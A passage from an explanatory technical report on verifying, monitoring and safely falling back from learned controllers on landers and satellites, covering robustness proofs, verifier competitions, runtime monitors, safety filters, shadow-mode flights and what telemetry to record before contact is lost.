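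Delays can do more harm, even to a loop with an excellent certificate. A more aggressive lander might answer each error with a correction 1.2 times as large. It overshoots, leaving a fifth of the error on the other side, and its long-run bound is 1.25W, a quarter of the original lander's 5W. If every command arrives one second late, the lander corrects the error it had a second earlier. It swings from side to side, and the swings grow by almost 10% per second even in still air. Changing W in the original proof would not reveal this instability.

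Engineers can extend a proof to cover errors in the modelled dynamics if they can bound those errors. The method of Wang and colleagues includes a block for modelling error and needs only a limit on the block's output for a given input. For the lander, the engineers might assume that the loop removes only a tenth of the error each second. The largest W then falls from 1.09 to 0.71 m, and the proof covers half thrust as well as wind. They could similarly add a one-second delay by treating the previous error as a second state variable, but only if somebody thinks of the delay first. A proof with a large W therefore protects well against unknown pushes but poorly against unknown changes in the vehicle.

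### Controllers that act on uncertain estimates

A controller never sees the true state, only an estimate of it. If the lander's position reading can be wrong by up to s metres, the misreading acts like an extra push of up to 0.2s, as in the earlier list of disturbances, and the true error at last contact could be as much as 1 + s. With a wind of 0.5 m, the touchdown bound is

0.107(1 + s) + 4.46(0.5 + 0.2s)

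which stays within 5 m for any s up to 2.66 m. This covers even a constant bias, which the residuals would not reveal.

Lin and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning to nonlinear vehicles. They divide the states into a grid and work backwards from the end of the run. For each state, they compute how close the vehicle comes to failure if disturbances and estimation errors are as bad as the assumed limits allow. The states from which it can fail form an unsafe set, which for the lander with W = 1.1 m would be every error above 0.84 m.

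Lin and colleagues first studied an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, which must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering. They tested how large a share of the network's errors on simulated images the proof could cover. They proved the aircraft safe for 20 seconds with error limits that covered 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7% the proof failed, but it succeeded with other settings of the same steering formula. Each calculation took at most two seconds.

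The limits fail to cover 0.32% of images, and each run uses many images. If the aircraft took one independent image per second, about 6% of 20-second runs would include an error beyond the limits. One such error would probably not send the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer apply to that run. The errors also came from a flight simulator, so the simulation gap affects the limits themselves.

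The second case was a rover inspired by a NASA concept for long drives across the Moon at night. It uses a camera to track its own movement. In the dark, the possible error in each position coordinate grows by 0.1 m every second, and the possible error in heading by 0.02 radians. Switching on the headlights resets the errors to zero but uses a lot of energy. The network that steers the rover learned to imitate a planner that repeatedly optimises the route ahead.

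Bounding the network's commands for every combination of 100 positions in each direction, 100 headings and 100 moments took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and computing the unsafe set took another 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues worked out the longest time the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state, and had it switch on its lights just before that time ran out. The rover had to switch on its lights slightly earlier with the network than with the planner, partly because the network imitated the planner imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its commands were loose. A silent run poses a very similar problem, and operators could use the same calculation to find out how long a vehicle can go without a correction from the ground.

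They also simulated 10,000 random runs of the planner from each state on the grid. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the proof found, because random errors rarely combine in the worst way.

All of this assumes that the engineers can put limits on the estimate. When a controller acts directly on camera images, a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, and limits on each pixel wide enough to allow for that would be useless. Estornell and colleagues instead model how each object moves in the image as the state changes, such as how an arm rotates, and derive the pixel limits from that. They tested the method on simulated cart-poles, pendulums and two-link arms. Fog or glare would still be an unmodelled disturbance unless somebody added it to the image model.

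### What current tools can handle

Researchers compare network verifiers each year in the competition VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner that year was α,β-CROWN, which Lin and colleagues used for their rover.

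The competition's problems show how much harder it is to verify control than to verify a network on its own. They include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but there the tools need to consider only small changes to particular images. The networks in the control problems are tiny:

| Problem | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
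| Safety certificates for common control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | About 90 seconds |
| Lyapunov function for a quadrotor moving in a plane | 275 | 6 | About 27 seconds |

The first of these networks does not include the plant. The quadrotor problem does, but its designers replaced the equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so that verifiers would only have to handle ReLUs. A proof therefore applies to that small network, and engineers would still have to bound the difference between it and the real quadrotor and add that bound to W.

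A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. Ladner and colleagues' competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, awards 10 for a right one, and includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. One entrant, SobolBox, can report a property as proved based on sampled points, and its developer describes such results as unsound. Researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write the second-place tool over two months. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, with no rounding, and Ladner and colleagues warn that results very close to the limit can depend on how a computer runs the network. A team that relies on a proof should therefore leave some margin and repeat the proof with a second, unrelated tool.

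For complete closed loops, the nearest equivalent is a set of problems from ARCH-COMP, another yearly competition. Akinwande and colleagues ran six tools on the 2025 problems after converting them all to discrete time steps. The requirement holds in eight of the twelve problems. The table shows how long CLIPPER and its closest rival, CORA from the Technical University of Munich, took to prove each of those eight.

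| System | State variables | Hidden layers of the controller | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 3 of 100 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Car steering to a goal | 4 | 1 of 500 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Rigid body turning in space | 6 | 3 of 64 | 30 | 3.5 s | No proof |
| Robot passing an obstacle | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
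| Same robot, controller trained for robustness | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 | No proof | No proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 50 | No proof | No proof |

Progress has been fast. On the steering car, a tool from 2022 took four and a half hours, while CLIPPER took 79 seconds. CORA is faster where the vehicle turns, probably because it encloses the states in more flexible shapes than boxes, which reduces wrapping. The robot's two controllers are the same size and perform the same task, but CLIPPER took an eighth as long on the one trained for robustness, and CORA about a thirty-sixth as long. This is only one pair of controllers, but it suggests that engineers who want a proof should plan for it during training.

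None of the six tools produced a proof for the docking spacecraft, even though it has only four state variables and linear equations of motion. The number of state variables is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The spacecraft's controller has larger layers than most of the others, and the spacecraft may start anywhere in a square 36 m wide, so the tools have to cover many different commands.

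These times are also for systems with almost no disturbance. The only nonzero disturbance that Akinwande and colleagues specify is at most 0.0001, on the speed of the steering car. The other proofs cover uncertainty about where the run starts, but not wind, a drifting sensor or a weak thruster. CLIPPER accepts a disturbance bound, and the method allows a different disturbance at every step. But each disturbance enlarges the reachable set, so engineers who need a W as large as the lander's should expect longer times and more inconclusive results.

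## Monitoring the controller in operation and switching to a fallback

The lander's proof holds for steady pushes of up to 1.09 m per second. If the wind is stronger than that after contact ends, nobody on the ground can notice or help, so the lander has to detect the problem and respond on its own. Engineers equip it with a runtime monitor, software that checks the system during operation and raises an alarm when a condition fails. They also give it a simpler fallback controller, which they have verified separately and which takes over after an alarm.

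Satellites already have a basic fallback called safe mode. Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe how a satellite with a fault uses this mode to charge its batteries and try to re-establish contact with the ground. Their programme at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed more selective interventions that keep a satellite on its mission. A lander needs similar interventions because it cannot stop and wait for instructions ten seconds before touchdown.

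### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitors compare a measurement with a fixed limit. Hobbs and colleagues' limits for a satellite working near another include a minimum distance, a speed limit that falls as the two get closer, a minimum battery charge, and a ban on pointing sensitive instruments at the Sun. InnoCube also flew with safety limits. Such checks need very little computing and no model of how the vehicle moves, but they tend to react late. In a steady wind of 1.3 m per second, the lander's error grows second by second from 1 m to 2.10, 2.98, 3.68, 4.25 and 4.70 m, and passes 5 m at the sixth second. An alarm at 3 m would fire about three seconds sooner than one at 5 m. The engineers could not set it much lower, because the modelled wind alone can push the lander 2.34 m off target.

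A residual check compares each measured state with the model's prediction. In the same wind, the residual is 1.3 m in the first second, when the error is only 2.10 m. The check responds directly to the disturbance, before its effects build up. However, it needs a reasonably good model and misses a constant sensor bias.

Engineers can also monitor whether the policy's inputs resemble those it met in training. Checking each reading separately would miss unusual combinations, so a common measure is the Mahalanobis distance

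d = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

where x is the list of current readings, μ is their average in training, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the readings varied together. Suppose that two readings had a correlation of 0.9 in training. If both are now one standard deviation above average, d is about 1.0. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, d is about 4.5, although neither reading is unusual by itself. An autoencoder, like the one that exposed the unexpected heading of Coursey and colleagues' drone, can do a similar job when the training inputs form a more complicated pattern.

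A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can raise false alarms and miss real failures. If the lander's policy was trained on errors of up to 8 m, every input it receives in the 1.3 m wind is familiar, so the monitor raises no alarm while the lander drifts to 5.91 m and fails. The monitor is mainly useful for detecting that the network is extrapolating, which a residual check cannot do.

The remaining kind of monitor checks whether the assumptions of a proof still hold. For the lander, it compares each residual with an alarm level derived from the disturbance bound W. As long as no residual exceeds the bound, the proof's conclusion applies to the run so far, but it applies to the rest of the run only if the disturbances stay within the bound.

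### A proof that comes with its own monitor

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, introduced a method of this kind, called Justified Speculative Control. They start from a proof about a simple controller that may choose among several commands in each state. The proof shows that any sequence of permitted commands is safe, provided that the vehicle moves according to the model's equations. An existing tool, ModelPlex, then derives two checks from the model, along with a proof that the checks are correct:

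- The controller monitor takes the current state and a proposed command, and passes if the proof permits that command.
- The model monitor takes the previous state, the command and the new state, and passes if the model's equations could have produced that change.

At every step, the program first runs the model monitor on what has just happened. If this check passes, the learning system may choose only commands that pass the controller monitor. If it fails, the learning system may choose any command. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never enters an unsafe state, even while learning, as long as the model is accurate.

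They tested the method on a simulated car that had to follow another car without hitting it or losing it. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. In a second experiment, the simulator shifted the distance between the cars by two units with a probability of 5%, a disturbance the model did not include. The table gives the results after 100,000 training steps for 12,848 starting states from which a safe outcome was possible.

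| Method | Shifts in distance | Crashed | Lost the lead car | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified Speculative Control | None | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Q-learning | None | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Justified Speculative Control | 5% | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Q-learning | 5% | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The proof predicts the absence of crashes in the first row. Q-learning is a weak baseline, because it had barely learned the task and crashed from 82% of starting states. The safe car was also a poor follower, losing the lead car 96% of the time.

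For unmodelled disturbances, the controller's response after the model monitor detects a mismatch is the important step. Fulton and Platzer then permit any command, because the list of safe commands came from a model that has just proved wrong. The system can experiment until it returns to conditions that fit the model, and a variant of the method rewards it for returning. When the disturbance was raised from 5% to 50%, the variant crashed from 34 starting states and the original from 41, a difference too small to mean much. But the safety guarantee ends as soon as the model fails, and a lander with eight seconds left has no time to experiment. It needs a fallback that engineers have verified for stronger disturbances than the policy's own proof covers.

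### Checking a certificate during the run

The model monitor looks back at the last step. The monitor that Henzinger and colleagues proposed for neural certificates looks ahead.

At each step, the monitor calculates a region containing every state the vehicle could reach within a set time, called the lookahead. It uses the equations of motion and the limits on the commands, so it doesn't need access to the policy. If the region contains no unsafe state, no further check is needed. Otherwise, the monitor finds the edge of the certified set between the current state and the unsafe one, and checks that the certificate's conditions hold there. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small pieces of the state space, so the monitor can check one piece quickly and then move on to neighbouring pieces within the region. If a check fails, the monitor raises the alarm.

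The monitor's lookahead must be longer than the time the fallback takes. Henzinger and colleagues show that if the fallback takes time h and the monitor observes the vehicle at intervals of ε, the monitor must look ahead h + 2ε and finish each check within one interval. If the fallback takes eight seconds and the monitor observes once a second, the lookahead is ten seconds.

The monitor was tested in a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with a new command every 0.1 seconds. Each certificate was used in 323 runs from random starting states.

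| Certificate network | Check before the flight | Runs flagged, 4-second lookahead | Runs flagged, 20-second lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Invalid, after 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

The monitor also flagged runs with a fourth certificate, an 8-layer network that the verifier had failed to judge within two hours. The checks took less than 16 of the 100 milliseconds available per step on average, though the satellite's own computer might be slower.

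A longer lookahead gives earlier warning of a faulty certificate, but it also covers more states that the satellite would never have entered. Either effect could explain the rise from 5 flagged runs to 181, and the counts do not show how many of those runs would have become unsafe. Henzinger and colleagues also point out that the monitor still predicts with the system model, and that a fallback may react too late if the vehicle is already near the edge of the certified set. Because a disturbance stronger than the model allows can move the vehicle outside the predicted region, this monitor also needs a residual check.

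### Noise, delay and false alarms

Sensors are noisy, so a residual check cannot raise an alarm every time a residual slightly exceeds the disturbance bound. Suppose the lander's monitor has its own position sensor, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Each residual contains the error in the new reading and 0.8 times the error in the previous one, so their combined standard deviation is 0.2 × √(1 + 0.8²) = 0.256 m. The modelled wind can add at most 0.5 m, so an alarm level three standard deviations above that is 0.5 + 3 × 0.256 = 1.27 m.

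In a steady wind of 1.3 m per second, this alarm has only about a 0.55 probability of firing at each step. Averaging the last four residuals cancels most of the noise, because each reading's error raises one residual and lowers the next. The standard deviation of the average is 0.066 m, which brings the alarm level down to 0.70 m.

| Steady push per second | Chance that one residual exceeds 1.27 m | Chance that a four-step average exceeds 0.70 m |
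|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m (modelled) | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 0.8 m | 3% | 93% |
| 1.1 m | 25% | Almost 100% |
| 1.3 m | 55% | Almost 100% |

The two alarms are equally unlikely to fire in the strongest modelled wind, but the averaging alarm detects much weaker excess winds. It is worse at detecting short gusts. A 2 m push that lasts one second in otherwise still air produces a four-step average of 0.5 m, which almost never sets off the averaging alarm, whereas the single-step alarm would almost always fire. Engineers can run both, but they will get more false alarms.

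At a false-alarm rate of 0.13% per check, the single-step alarm would fire falsely in about 1.3% of ten-second descents in the strongest modelled wind. If 1 descent in 100 met a wind beyond the model, more than half of all alarms would be false. On a satellite with one check per second, the same rate would give over 100 false alarms a day, and operators would soon switch the monitor off.

Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but increases missed ones. The lander has room for a compromise because the designers modelled pushes of 0.5 m and the proof covers pushes of 1.09 m. With the four-step average, an alarm level of 0.80 m would give a false alarm at 0.5 m, or miss a push of 1.09 m, less than once in 100,000 checks. A wide safety margin also makes a controller easier to monitor. These figures assume that sensor errors are independent and normally distributed. Real sensors produce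 more large errors than a normal distribution predicts, so engineers should measure the false-alarm rate on recorded flights.

The four-step average also takes time. If the monitor starts when contact ends, its first average is ready at second 4, which leaves six seconds for recovery. Whether that is enough depends on the fallback.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The standard arrangement for handing over control is called Simplex. A high-performance controller that engineers cannot fully verify runs the system, a monitor watches it, and a verified fallback stands by. Simplex remains the usual proposal for learned controllers, and Zheng and colleagues make it the runtime layer of their 2026 research agenda.

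Hobbs and colleagues write the switching rule as

actual command = policy's command, if the resulting path stays in the safe set
actual command = fallback's command, otherwise

The rule works only if the fallback can still succeed from every state in the safe set. For the lander, the set "error at most 5 m" does not meet this condition. A lander with an error of 4.9 m meets the requirement at that moment, but in a strong wind there may be no controller that can keep the error within 5 m until touchdown.

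Suppose the lander's fallback is the full-thrust rule from the simulated tests, which moves it towards the target line at up to 1.1 m per second. In a wind of 1.3 m per second, the error still grows under this fallback, but at only 0.2 m per second.

| Fallback takes over at | Error at that moment | Error at touchdown |
|---|---|---|
| Second 1 | 2.10 m | 3.90 m |
| Second 2 | 2.98 m | 4.58 m |
| Second 3 | 3.68 m | 5.08 m |
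| Second 4 | 4.25 m | 5.45 m |
| Never | – | 5.91 m |

The fallback must take over by second 2, when the lander is still 2 m inside its limit. The four-step average is almost certain to fire, but too late to save the descent. The less reliable single-step alarm does better, with about an 87% chance of firing by second 2. A two-step average with an alarm level of 0.89 m has a 99.9% chance of firing at second 2.

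Engineers should therefore first find the last moment at which the fallback can succeed, then choose the averaging time to meet that deadline. The deadline depends on the disturbance. In a wind of 1.2 m per second, the fallback can start as late as second 5, and the four-step average is quick enough.

Engineers can calculate the deadline before the flight, or the onboard computer can calculate it during the flight. Hobbs and colleagues call the first approach explicit, because engineers work out the safe set in advance, and the second implicit, because the computer repeatedly simulates what the fallback would do from the current state. An implicit check can be badly wrong if it simulates the wrong disturbance. At second 4, it would predict that full thrust brings the lander to within 0.65 m of its target if it used the modelled push of 0.5 m, but would correctly predict a miss of 5.45 m if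 it used the measured average of 1.3 m. The simulation should use the disturbance indicated by the residuals whenever this is larger than the modelled one.

A false alarm does little harm if the fallback is good. The fallback here, full thrust, would bring the lander down within 1.6 m of its target in the modelled wind and with accurate readings. The designers would not use it all the time because it burns a lot of fuel.

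### Safety filters

A safety filter changes the policy's command only as much as necessary. In Hobbs and colleagues' version, the filter picks the command u that minimises

‖policy's command − u‖²

subject to one constraint for each safety limit. Each constraint comes from a barrier function and ensures that the command cannot take the vehicle out of the safe set.

For the lander with a disturbance bound of 1.0 m, the filter must keep |e + u| at or below 4 m so that the largest disturbance cannot take the error past 5 m. At an error of 4.5 m, the policy normally commands a move of −0.9 m, which brings |e + u| to 3.6 m, so the filter does not change the command. If the network wrongly commanded no thrust, the filter would change the command to −0.5 m.

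The filter protects well against a faulty policy but poorly against an unmodelled disturbance. In the wind of 1.3 m per second, it would pass all of the policy's commands until the error exceeded 5 m, because each would have been safe under the assumed bound. Raising the bound to 1.3 m would not help near the limit, because from an error of 5 m even full thrust leaves the lander 5.2 m off, so the filter would have no safe command to choose.

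Hobbs and colleagues combined the two approaches in a system that enforced 14 limits at once. It used a filter for most of them and a switch for those that barrier functions could not express, such as total fuel use. Limits can conflict, for instance when pointing an antenna at the ground also points a camera at the Sun. The team's prototype interface lets operators rank the limits or turn some off. For a silent run, engineers have to set the ranking beforehand.

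They also found that policies trained with the filter switched on came to rely on it in risky states, instead of learning to behave safely themselves, unless the training reward penalised interventions. Such a policy's safety record is partly due to the filter, so engineers should test the policy without the filter before relying on the pair as two layers of protection.

### When everything depends on one sensor

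A fallback cannot correct a fault it shares with the policy. Suppose the policy, the monitor and the fallback all read the same position sensor, which starts reading 6 m too high as contact ends. The reading jumps from 1 m to 7 m, and the residual alarm fires at once. The fallback then thrusts at full power towards where the target line would be if the reading were correct. In still air, the lander touches down 5.6 m from the real target. Without the alarm, the policy would have stayed in control and missed by 5.25 m, slightly less than the fallback, because it responds more gently to the false reading.

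If the bias had grown by 0.1 m per second instead of jumping, the residual would have been only 0.1 m, far too small to set off any alarm. The engineers would have seen a normal descent in the monitor's records.

The usual remedy is a second sensor that works in a different way, such as a camera beside a radar. If their readings differ by more than noise explains, at least one sensor is wrong. With three sensors, software can also reject the one that differs from the other two, provided those two don't share a fault. A monitor can also identify the wrong component as faulty, as when the ispace lander's software discarded correct altitude readings after the lander crossed a cliff. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a component whose assumptions have failed should output "unknown" or "degraded" instead of a plausible value. The fallback can then at least use a rule that doesn't depend on the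 suspect sensor, such as holding the lander upright and slowing its descent.

### Shadow mode

Before engineers let a monitor take control of a real vehicle, they often run it in shadow mode. The monitor receives live data and records its alarms and proposed interventions, but cannot act on them.

AFRL (2026) announced on 28 July 2026 that its engineers had tested a learned controller in orbit. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning and uploaded it to a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units. The network controlled the satellite's orientation, steered it to its objective and avoided hazardous conditions within a single orbit and without human intervention. The flight also carried two kinds of monitor. A "watchdog" detects when the network is approaching unverified situations, so that a backup can take over. "Guardrails" check the satellite's state and the network's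 outputs, and intervene near preset safety boundaries. Both ran in shadow mode throughout the flight, meaning that they monitored the network but did not act on the satellite.

AFRL's announcement supports the claim that one neural network successfully controlled one satellite on one occasion, about a year after InnoCube's flight. This is narrower than AFRL's own description of neural network control as now proven in orbit. The announcement gives no figures for how often the monitors would have intervened, or for how many of those interventions would have been correct. The flight is therefore evidence that such monitors can run alongside a learned controller in space, but not yet that they protect it.

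Shadow mode is good for measuring false alarms under real noise and for checking that the monitor keeps up with the vehicle, but even for these purposes one orbit is a small sample. A monitor that checks once a second makes 5,400 checks in a 90-minute orbit. If none raised an alarm, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be about 1 in 1,800 checks, which still allows 48 false alarms a day. Successive checks are not independent, so the real limit is weaker. If the satellite met no dangerous disturbance, the flight provides almost no evidence about missed alarms.

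Shadow mode cannot show what would have happened if the monitor had acted. In the lander's 1.3 m wind, a shadow monitor with a two-step average would log an alarm at second 2, followed by the policy's descent to a miss of 5.91 m. Engineers can calculate in simulation that the fallback would have landed 4.58 m off, but this assumes that the thrusters deliver full power, the wind would have stayed the same, and the handover works. The fallback might have started with outdated readings, or the monitor might have switched back and forth between the two controllers. Any alarms after second 2 are also hard to interpret, because the lander would have taken a different path if the monitor had acted.

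Engineers can fill part of this gap by forcing a handover. On a satellite, they could do this at several orientations and speeds in the middle of a ground pass, when operators can still intervene. Such tests show whether the fallback works from ordinary states, but not whether it would work from the states in which a real alarm fires.

Another shadow test is planned for a vehicle that will lose contact. The Vanguard USA's *In Orbit Aerospace pivots to onboard spacecraft autonomy* reports that In Orbit Aerospace developed its INTELLACT software partly because plasma cuts off communication with vehicles during re-entry. The software is due to fly in shadow mode in early 2027 on HyperSTEP, an AFRL and NASA mission.

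### A booster that diverted itself

SpaceX's Starship flight 15, on 13 November 2026, is an example of a monitor that can switch to a fallback by itself. The Super Heavy booster was meant to return to its launch site in Texas, where mechanical arms on the tower would catch it. Malik (2026), in *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' landing catch after launch*, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the booster was initially cleared for the catch, then detected a guidance, navigation and control problem and aborted by itself. It diverted to a contingency landing area offshore, hovered and shut down its engines. Its flight termination system, which destroys a vehicle in an emergency, then went off just above the water. Neither Malik nor EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026) reports a learned controller on board.

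The fallback suited a vehicle that might hit a tower, because it needed less precision than the catch and kept any failure over water. But SpaceX lost the booster by diverting it, so a false alarm here would be far more expensive than the lander's extra fuel.

Nobody outside SpaceX can yet say whether the alarm came early or late. The spokesperson said the abort happened late in the coasting phase, whereas Malik thought the problem appeared during the landing burn that follows. According to EconoTimes, SpaceX said low fuel mass had ended an earlier engine burn too soon, and the company was still investigating the root cause.

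Because the booster diverted, SpaceX did not learn whether the tower could have caught it. AFRL's shadow test left the opposite question open, because its engineers saw what the network did but not what their monitors would have achieved.

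## Choosing what to record and transmit before contact is lost

If the lander's monitor detects a strong wind after contact ends and switches to the fallback, nobody on the ground will find out unless the lander stores or sends data that survives the descent. The designers have to choose that data in advance because they cannot take more measurements after a crash.

### A landing that left no data

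NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which ran conventional software, reached Mars on 3 December 1999. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, described the loss of contact in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). At 12:02 p.m. Pacific time the lander turned to the attitude needed to enter the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth and ended the signal, as planned. It should have touched down at 12:14 and begun transmitting from the surface 24 minutes later, but nobody heard from it again.

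The project team had chosen not to send any data during the descent because money was very tight and they spent it only on work that directly helped the lander to land safely. The board called this "a defensible project decision, but an indefensible programmatic one", because without that data the designers of later landers could not tell what to fix.

An orbiter's camera then photographed more than 300 square kilometres of the landing area. Each pixel covered 1.5 m, so the lander would have filled one or two of the nearly 150 million pixels in an image. Three organisations searched the images and found nothing conclusive. Stanford University reported a faint radio signal, but it came from the university's own receiver.

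The board therefore had to work from designs, ground tests and data from the cruise to Mars. It considered 33 possible failures, dismissed only two as implausible and rated seven as plausible. The best supported of the seven was a false touchdown signal from the landing legs. Each leg had a sensor that detected touchdown so that the software could stop the engines. In ground tests, the sensors often gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded. In flight, the legs would unfold while the lander still hung from its parachute. The software should have ignored these early signals, but it stored them. At 40 metres it would have started to act on touchdown signals, found a stored one and stopped the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of 2.4.

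The board had little doubt about this explanation, but could only call it the most probable cause. It showed that the lander would almost certainly have failed in this way if it got down to 40 m, but could not show that it got that low. A micrometeoroid hole in the heat shield, for example, could have destroyed it earlier. A single transmitted bit, set when the software stored a touchdown signal, would have shown whether the fault occurred. Two small probes that travelled with the lander also lost contact, and the board could not name a most probable cause in their case.

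The board's main recommendation for the lander then planned for 2001 was to send telemetry during entry, descent and landing. It also advised adding a low-gain transmitting antenna, whose broad beam does not need to point accurately at Earth. Descent telemetry later helped ispace trace the loss of its HAKUTO-R lander in 2023 to altitude measurements that the software had rejected.

### Starting from an investigator's questions

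The missing bit was part of the software's internal memory, which designers can easily overlook when they list ordinary measurements such as speed and temperature. They are less likely to miss it if they start from the questions an investigator will ask.

| Question | Signals that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the policy compute the commands it should have? | Its exact inputs and outputs, its version, and its internal memory |
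| Did its inputs match reality? | Raw sensor readings, including rejected ones, and an independent sensor |
| Did the actuators carry out the commands? | Commands after any safety filter, and the measured thrust or wheel speed |
| Which controller was in command, and why? | Monitor values, alarms, switches between controllers, and a count of commands received |
| In what order did things happen? | Times from one clock, or from clocks with known offsets |

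To check for a computing fault on board, engineers replay the recorded inputs through the same policy and compare its commands with the recorded ones. If the commands match, engineers can rule out such a fault and look for the cause in the sensors, the actuators, the disturbances or the policy's training.

Replay needs more complete data than operators normally keep. InnoCube's policy ran once a second and took 39 inputs, including readings from the current second and the previous one. The telemetry that Djebko and colleagues published has only one sample every two seconds. If each sample holds only the current readings, engineers would have to guess some of the 39 inputs at every step. Recording all 39 inputs every two seconds would avoid this, because each record would also contain the readings from the second in between.

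InnoCube can also store several network files and load any of them on command, so the records need to identify the one in use. A 32-bit checksum of the file, sent once per run, is enough. Safety limits on the satellite cut back commands that were too strong, so investigators need both the policy's original command and the one that reached the wheels. Otherwise, they may blame the policy for an intervention by the safety software.

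A policy with a memory of earlier steps, such as the puck-pushing policy of Peng and colleagues, can respond to the same readings with different commands. To reproduce its commands, engineers need a copy of its memory from the start of the recording. Replaying the readings regenerates the later memory values, and saving a new copy every few seconds lets the replay resume after a gap.

The loss of Lunar Trailblazer, a NASA Moon probe with conventional software, shows why telemetry should include simple counters and settings. Operators lost contact with the probe a day after its launch in February 2025. According to NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025), the designers had omitted the command counter from the telemetry, which confused the operators about the state of the probe. The operators corrected the direction of the solar panels but not the setting in permanent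 memory, so every restart turned the panels away from the Sun again. Investigators need both the setting in use and the one that a restart would load.

Eurasia Review recommends linking each autonomous decision to the rule, sensor information, software version and resources behind it. Power was the crucial resource for Lunar Trailblazer. The review board concluded that an expert who looked at the battery's charge before contact ended would have seen a serious problem.

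Clock errors can look like disturbances. Suppose the lander's error falls from 5 m to 4 m and then 3.2 m in still air, but the command log runs one second late. Engineers would pair the 4 m reading with the command for 5 m, predict that the error would fall to 3.0 m, and infer a push of 0.2 m that never happened. A real one-second delay in the thrusters would look similar in the logs. To distinguish a logging error from a thruster delay, the lander should use the same clock to record when the policy issued each command and when the thruster fired.

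### Why the estimated state is not enough

If operators save only the state estimate on which the policy acts, they lose the evidence of any fault in the estimator, the software that combines the sensor readings. Replay still succeeds because the policy's commands fit the estimate, and the residuals may also be small. A log of only HAKUTO-R's estimated altitude would have shown a normal descent to zero. The rejected altimeter readings, recorded with the time and reason for each rejection, reveal the fault.

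InnoCube's experiments estimated the satellite's orientation by adding up a gyroscope's measurements of its rotation. A gyroscope that reads 0.01 degrees per second too high would put the estimate 9 degrees off after 15 minutes, even if the telemetry showed the satellite exactly on target. Djebko and colleagues acknowledge that any remaining bias is difficult to determine without an external reference. The satellite also has sun sensors, which these experiments did not use. Even readings too coarse to steer by can expose a large drift, so they are worth recording.

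Actuators need a similar cross-check. During a wheel test in December 2025, InnoCube's measured wheel speed jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute. The satellite's orientation did not change, so the jump must have been a measurement error. An investigator who had only the command and the measured speed could easily have concluded that the wheel had malfunctioned.

### A data budget

Take a policy with 40 inputs and four outputs, each stored as a 16-bit number. One sample needs

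(40 + 4) × 16 = 704 bits

so the recording rate is 704 bits per second at one sample a second and 35,200 at fifty. Eight further measurements, a 32-bit time and 16 bits of monitor states would add 176 bits, or a quarter more, to each sample.

Storage is rarely a problem, because an hour of the basic samples takes about 0.3 megabytes at one sample a second and 16 megabytes at fifty. Transmission is much harder. The table gives the time needed to send a ten-second recording of the 44 numbers at Mars Polar Lander's planned data rates and over a very weak link.

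| Link | Bits per second | One sample a second | Fifty samples a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay through an orbiter | 128,000 | 0.06 s | 2.8 s |
| Direct to a 70-metre antenna on Earth | 12,600 | 0.6 s | 28 s |
| Direct to a 34-metre antenna on Earth | 2,100 | 3.4 s | 2.8 minutes |
| Very weak link | 8 | 15 minutes | 12 hours |

Only the relay could transmit fifty samples a second in real time. Designers can shrink each sample by leaving out values that engineers can reconstruct. Of InnoCube's 39 inputs, 16 repeat readings from the previous second, three repeat the last wheel command, and four can be calculated from other inputs. The other 16 are new each second. Keeping only these and the three outputs takes 304 bits per sample instead of 672. Reconstruction fails if the satellite skips a step, so each sample should include a short checksum of the complete input list.

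Rounding can also make a replay inexact. If the policy reads more precise numbers than the recorder stores, the replayed commands will differ slightly from the originals, and engineers have to decide how much difference to accept. They can avoid the difference by rounding the readings to 16 bits before the policy uses them.

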